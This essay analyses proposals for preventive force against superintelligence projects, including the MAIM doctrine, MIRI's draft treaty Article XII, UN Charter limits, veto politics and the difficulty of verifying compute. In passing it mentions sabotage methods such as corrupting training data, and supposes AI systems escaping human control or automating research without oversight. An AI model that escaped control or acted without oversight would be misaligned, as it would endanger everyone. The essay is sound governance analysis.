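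A project could expect an attack if *any* rival believed that it posed an unacceptable risk, so the most frightened government would decide for everyone. Less severe measures might not need the Security Council's approval, since espionage is not force and, if Corn and Jensen are right, corrupting training data probably isn't either. Bombing a data centre would plainly violate the Charter unless the Council had authorised it or the attacker was acting in self-defence.

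Hendrycks and colleagues claim that above-ground data centres are vulnerable, and Iran's strikes in March 2026 support this. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged another in Bahrain, which disrupted online services in the region. These were not preventive strikes, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and it hit commercial computing rather than a project whose future products it feared. They are weaker evidence that bombing would stop an AI project, since a developer with sites in several countries can move its work. Building underground would be safer, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

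### Detection, red lines and escalation

MAIM has drawn much the same criticisms as earlier doctrines of preventive force. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold adds that states can barely observe each other's AI development and that a sudden advance could surprise them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare attacks on them anyway, so it is better to have agreed steps and inspections. This is partly right, but they compare MAIM only with an unregulated race. Governments could also treat sabotage as needing outside approval, and MAIM might make that harder. Hendrycks and Khoja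 expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" superintelligence, which would help states with a weak case for sabotage as much as those with a strong one.

Another dispute is about red lines, the points at which a state would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, objects that this might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections run from months to years, and that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid.

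That example involves a sudden and obvious event, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a state could expand its data centres and training in small steps, none large enough to provoke an attack. Delaney also gives the counter-argument that a rival could show what it won't tolerate by starting with minor sabotage. This might work if the victim knew who had attacked it and why. But the covert attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend are useful partly because the victim may mistake them for ordinary faults, in which case it would not know it had been warned.

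Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that MAIM could escalate into war. They argue that if developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Agreeing not to fortify data centres would help, but ordinary security creates the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep their models' weights away from terrorists, and it is hard to build defences that stop terrorists and well-funded criminals but reliably let in a foreign intelligence service.

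Deterrence may also fail because, as Abecassis and the RAND critics both point out, a developer whose project is sabotaged ends up little worse off than if it had stopped voluntarily. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 50. If a rival destroys the project, the state loses only the 50, so it gains on average by trying unless the chance of sabotage is above 95%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because protecting the project would cost money and refusing to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions.

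Nuclear deterrence avoids this weakness because the victim can strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple comparison. Let *V* be the gain from a successful first strike, π the chance that it succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of striking. If waiting is worth roughly nothing either way, striking pays only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

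If a strike has a 10% chance of success, and the attacker loses 10 by striking and another 1,000 to retaliation if the strike fails, the prize must exceed 9,100 to justify striking. Without retaliation, it must exceed only 100. In a race to build AI as capable as humans, the loser may be unable to retaliate, and a state that held back would also suffer if the winner lost control of its system, so waiting is less safe than it was during the Cold War.

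Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, since rivals would disrupt a project before it succeeded. But that makes it a doctrine of preventive force, so states would face the same difficulty of judging a danger early. In September 2025 they compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months later the United States and Israel began a much larger war with Iran, and inspectors still could not find its uranium. The comparison therefore weakens the case for a plan that depends on sabotage leading to more inspection.

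Delaney estimates how likely the threat is to slow American AI development, assuming China would be the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would cause a delay of at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25%. Raising each estimate to 80% would give 51%, and lowering each to 50% would give 13%, so the result depends heavily on three guesses about what governments will think.

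Delaney also observes that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current international norms, although cyberattacks are not. He sees this as a reason to doubt that China would attack. If he is right, a rule against preventive force would restrain physical attacks more than the cyberattacks that would probably come first.

### Article XII of the draft treaty

The second plan comes from MIRI. In September 2025, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A draft treaty accompanied the book. That November, members of MIRI's governance team published a revised version with detailed commentary as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis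 et al., 2025).

The treaty would ban AI training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also prohibit clusters equivalent to more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about eighteen days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24.

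Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to the bombing of AI hardware. Its main terms are:

- Evidence: there must be "credible evidence" that someone is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence.
- Last resort: except in emergencies, a state first tries measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
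- Who may act: any single member of the treaty may use force that is necessary and proportionate, against members and non-members alike.
- Limits: the action may not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government, and it has to stop once the threat has ended.
- Public statement: the attacker explains its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, either at once or "as soon as security permits".
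- No reprisals: members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms, or to treat it as aggression.
- Review: an Executive Council judges afterwards whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

The two versions of Article XII are nearly identical, but the September draft required the Executive Council to report its review to a conference of all the members. The November version drops that requirement, so the other members might learn less about why the Council cleared an attack.

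Scher and colleagues defend spelling out the use of force in the treaty. They argue that, with or without such terms, states would probably attack a project they thought might kill everyone, and that explicit terms let members warn others and limit abuse. The argument is reasonable, and Article XII does more than MAIM to hold an attacker to account. The treaty also benefits its members, who can keep using AI chips under supervision.

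The treaty's weakest term is "credible evidence", because it sets no level of probability and does not require anyone outside the attacking government to assess the evidence beforehand. When the feared harm is human extinction, comparing expected harms justifies a strike on almost any suspicion. Suppose that a strike on a nuclear power's data centre carries a 1% chance of a war that kills 500 million people, an expected loss of 5 million lives. If the strike were certain to avert a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, it would have the lower expected harm once the chance of that catastrophe exceeded about 0.06%. If the strike had only a one-in-ten chance of averting it, the threshold would rise to about 0.6%, which no intelligence agency can distinguish from 0.1%.

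The review after an attack is stronger than the letter that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires. If the Executive Council finds against an attacker, it can impose extra monitoring, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or even recommend action against it. But the listed remedies don't include compensation for the target, which Buchanan and Keohane's scheme of reviews and penalties does include. And a state that secretly sabotages a rival can delay its public statement for as long as it claims security requires, which leaves the Council with nothing to review.

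Members can also ask for a ruling before striking. A member notifies the one it suspects, which must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then investigate and recommend Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues hope that these short deadlines will persuade members to wait. However, the treaty does not oblige them to wait, and they need no one's consent to strike. That makes a strike easier to order than a short-notice inspection, which needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council.

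### The Charter and states outside the treaty

Article XII invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that superintelligence may develop too quickly for states to wait. But training a model is not an armed attack, and a data centre is not a sign that one is imminent. Most of the action the treaty calls "pre-emptive" is preventive force. It would need a much wider reading of self-defence than the Bush administration's, which concerned weapons and which other governments still did not accept.

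The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not close this gap. They are UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. The Security Council approved the sanctions, which did not involve force, but did not expressly approve any of the attacks. The list shows only that strong states use force against programmes they fear.

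Treaty members cannot solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other treaty. A treaty also creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This treaty would therefore not prohibit a non-member from training a model of any size. If a treaty member bombed a non-member's data centre, the non-member would keep its right of self-defence, and the promise of no reprisals would not bind it.

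The attacker is in a better position when the target is also a member, because the target accepted the treaty's terms when it joined. A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether it can consent years in advance to an attack it opposes when it happens. The promise not to retaliate also covers only actions that meet the treaty's terms, and the target would have to judge during the attack whether the attack met those terms. A government that believed it had broken no rule would consider itself free to respond.

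A state that left the treaty could still be attacked if it later sought superintelligence. It would also have to give twelve months' notice and export or disable its large chip clusters. The commentary compares this to the UN's treatment of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still came under sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006. But those sanctions bound every state because the Security Council had imposed them, and a treaty council would not have the power to bind every state.

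The Security Council could lawfully make limits on AI training binding on all UN members, because the Charter requires them to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it similarly adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups but does not authorise force. A resolution on AI could likewise set the limits first and leave any decision about force to a later vote.

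### Two great powers with vetoes

The United States and China lead the development of AI, and each can veto the Security Council's decisions. The Council therefore could not authorise force against either state's project if that state objected. If Inis Claude's comparison of the veto to a fuse is right, this is how the system should work, but it also means that the Council cannot act against the states most likely to build superintelligence first.

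Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, though others could join later. Short-notice inspections would need consensus, so each country could block inspections of its own sites. If the Council reviewed attacks by the same rule, a member that carried out an attack could also block a finding against itself. By contrast, the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have put atomic energy under international control and removed the veto over punishing violators, but the Soviet Union would not accept it.

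To compare the effects of different voting rules, suppose that five states judge a project separately. Each has a 10% chance of concluding that a harmless project is intolerable, and a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous one.

| Who has to agree before an attack | Harmless project attacked | Dangerous project attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 99.8% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 84% |
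| Two particular states | 1% | 49% |
| All five | Less than 0.01% | 17% |

Both MAIM and Article XII let any one state act, so they would stop nearly every dangerous project but also hit many harmless ones. Requiring three states to agree would prevent almost all of the mistaken strikes and still stop most dangerous projects. The advantage shrinks if the states rely on the same intelligence, because they will make the same mistakes. Rules that give some states a veto would fail to stop a project belonging to one of those states, since that state would refuse.

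Authorisation could work better against a project in a third country, because the United States and China would both have reason to fear the project and neither would be protecting its own industry. But Russia, France and Britain also have vetoes in the Security Council, and they would have no seats on the treaty's Executive Council unless the two founders admitted them. The United States and China might therefore agree on an attack that the treaty allowed but the UN Charter did not. A smaller state might also reasonably suspect them of protecting their lead in AI.

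The United States and China would have to rely mainly on agreed restraint between themselves. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on slowing development, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). But in the same month Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, called on the American government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" (physical force) measures, according to Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the idea.

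The number of inspections would probably be hard to settle in any agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. Scher and colleagues would allow up to twenty short-notice inspections a year in each country, on top of permanent monitoring at large data centres.

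### What outsiders can find out about an AI project

Any body that authorised or reviewed force would need evidence about what a project was building. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments could look at the same project and reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and both might go to war expecting to win.

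Computing power can be hard to estimate from outside, although it seems the easiest thing to measure because large data centres are visible from space and use a great deal of electricity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that outside estimates of the computing used to train the company's models have typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

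If a capable model needed less computing than outsiders thought, AI projects are no less dangerous, because its developer was getting more from each operation and a smaller hidden project could match it. For example, if outsiders believed that a leading model took 5 × 10^26 operations, they would expect a secret site with 60,000 H100 chips to need about 240 days to train one like it. If the true figure were 10^26, the site would need 48 days, and a government that had planned on eight months to negotiate would have less than two months.

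backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, calls the figures very bad news for international agreements that depend on tracking computing power. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic was describing *most* of its models, so its largest may still have used more. Nesov is right about the wording. The treaty's ban would also catch such models easily, since 10^26 operations is a hundred times its limit. The greater difficulty is that better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing needed, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. A few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research, and they are much harder to find than a data centre.

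Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion for domestic law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, and the company has proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Missing a model under a domestic law means that a few safety reports aren't filed, but an error could start a war if states used the same kind of threshold to decide whom to bomb.

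Even an accurate count of chips would not show how they were being used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) compares two example companies. One uses 66% of its computing to make AI more capable. The other has slowed down, and uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers. The two could have identical buildings and electricity bills. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job their chips run and let auditors check the logs. They think a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Even then, a developer with a million H100 chips might be able to hide 60,000 of them, the number in the example above.

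A council could ask for technical measurements instead. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and Kaplan published Anthropic's record in response. Both records are self-reported, and as Kaplan explains, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its score stayed the same.

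Outsiders with access to a company's internal records can learn more, though not always enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee it and how the company uses its computing. It also describes a plan to bring in independent evaluators. One evaluator, the American organisation METR, has examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were very unsure what it meant. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors.

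Hendrycks and Khoja propose the full automation of AI research as the red line for MAIM. Even with a company's co-operation, METR was uncertain how far AI had accelerated that company's research, so a foreign intelligence service would probably do worse. If a council saw only a redacted report, its members could not check the conclusions. An agency that could hold companies' secrets as the IAEA holds intelligence would help, if governments and companies trusted it.

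Intent is easier to establish than it was for nuclear programmes, because many AI companies openly say they want to build systems that surpass humans at every cognitive task. But if every leading developer announces the same aim, an "activities aimed at" test like the one in Article XII covers them all, and the decision about which to attack has to rest on capability, which outsiders measure badly.

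### What UN bodies can do now

The UN has no inspectorate for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members serve as individual experts. The Panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and publishes an annual report, which informs a yearly discussion among governments. It covers only non-military uses and makes no policy recommendations. The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 over US objections.

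The Panel could still help by describing which capabilities are dangerous and how reliable the measurements are. If governments had accepted that description before a crisis, an accuser would find it harder to invent its own standard. But the Panel cannot enter a data centre or demand a company's records, so it could not judge a claim that a particular project was about to become dangerous.

The Security Council has debated AI since July 2023, when Britain called its first meeting on the subject, but it has the power to do more. It could declare a particular project a threat to peace, impose sanctions, or create a team of inspectors, as it did for Iraq in 1991. The inspectors would need to include people who understand how to train AI models, and most of those people work for the companies that would be inspected. Any permanent member could veto these steps.

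Fact-finding may offer a way around the veto, at least in law. The Council's power to investigate disputes comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, under which a party to a dispute must abstain from voting. If China complained about an American project, the United States arguably could not veto an inquiry. But permanent members have seldom followed this rule, and they can avoid it by calling the matter a "situation" rather than a dispute. Investigators would also need American consent to enter a data centre in the United States.
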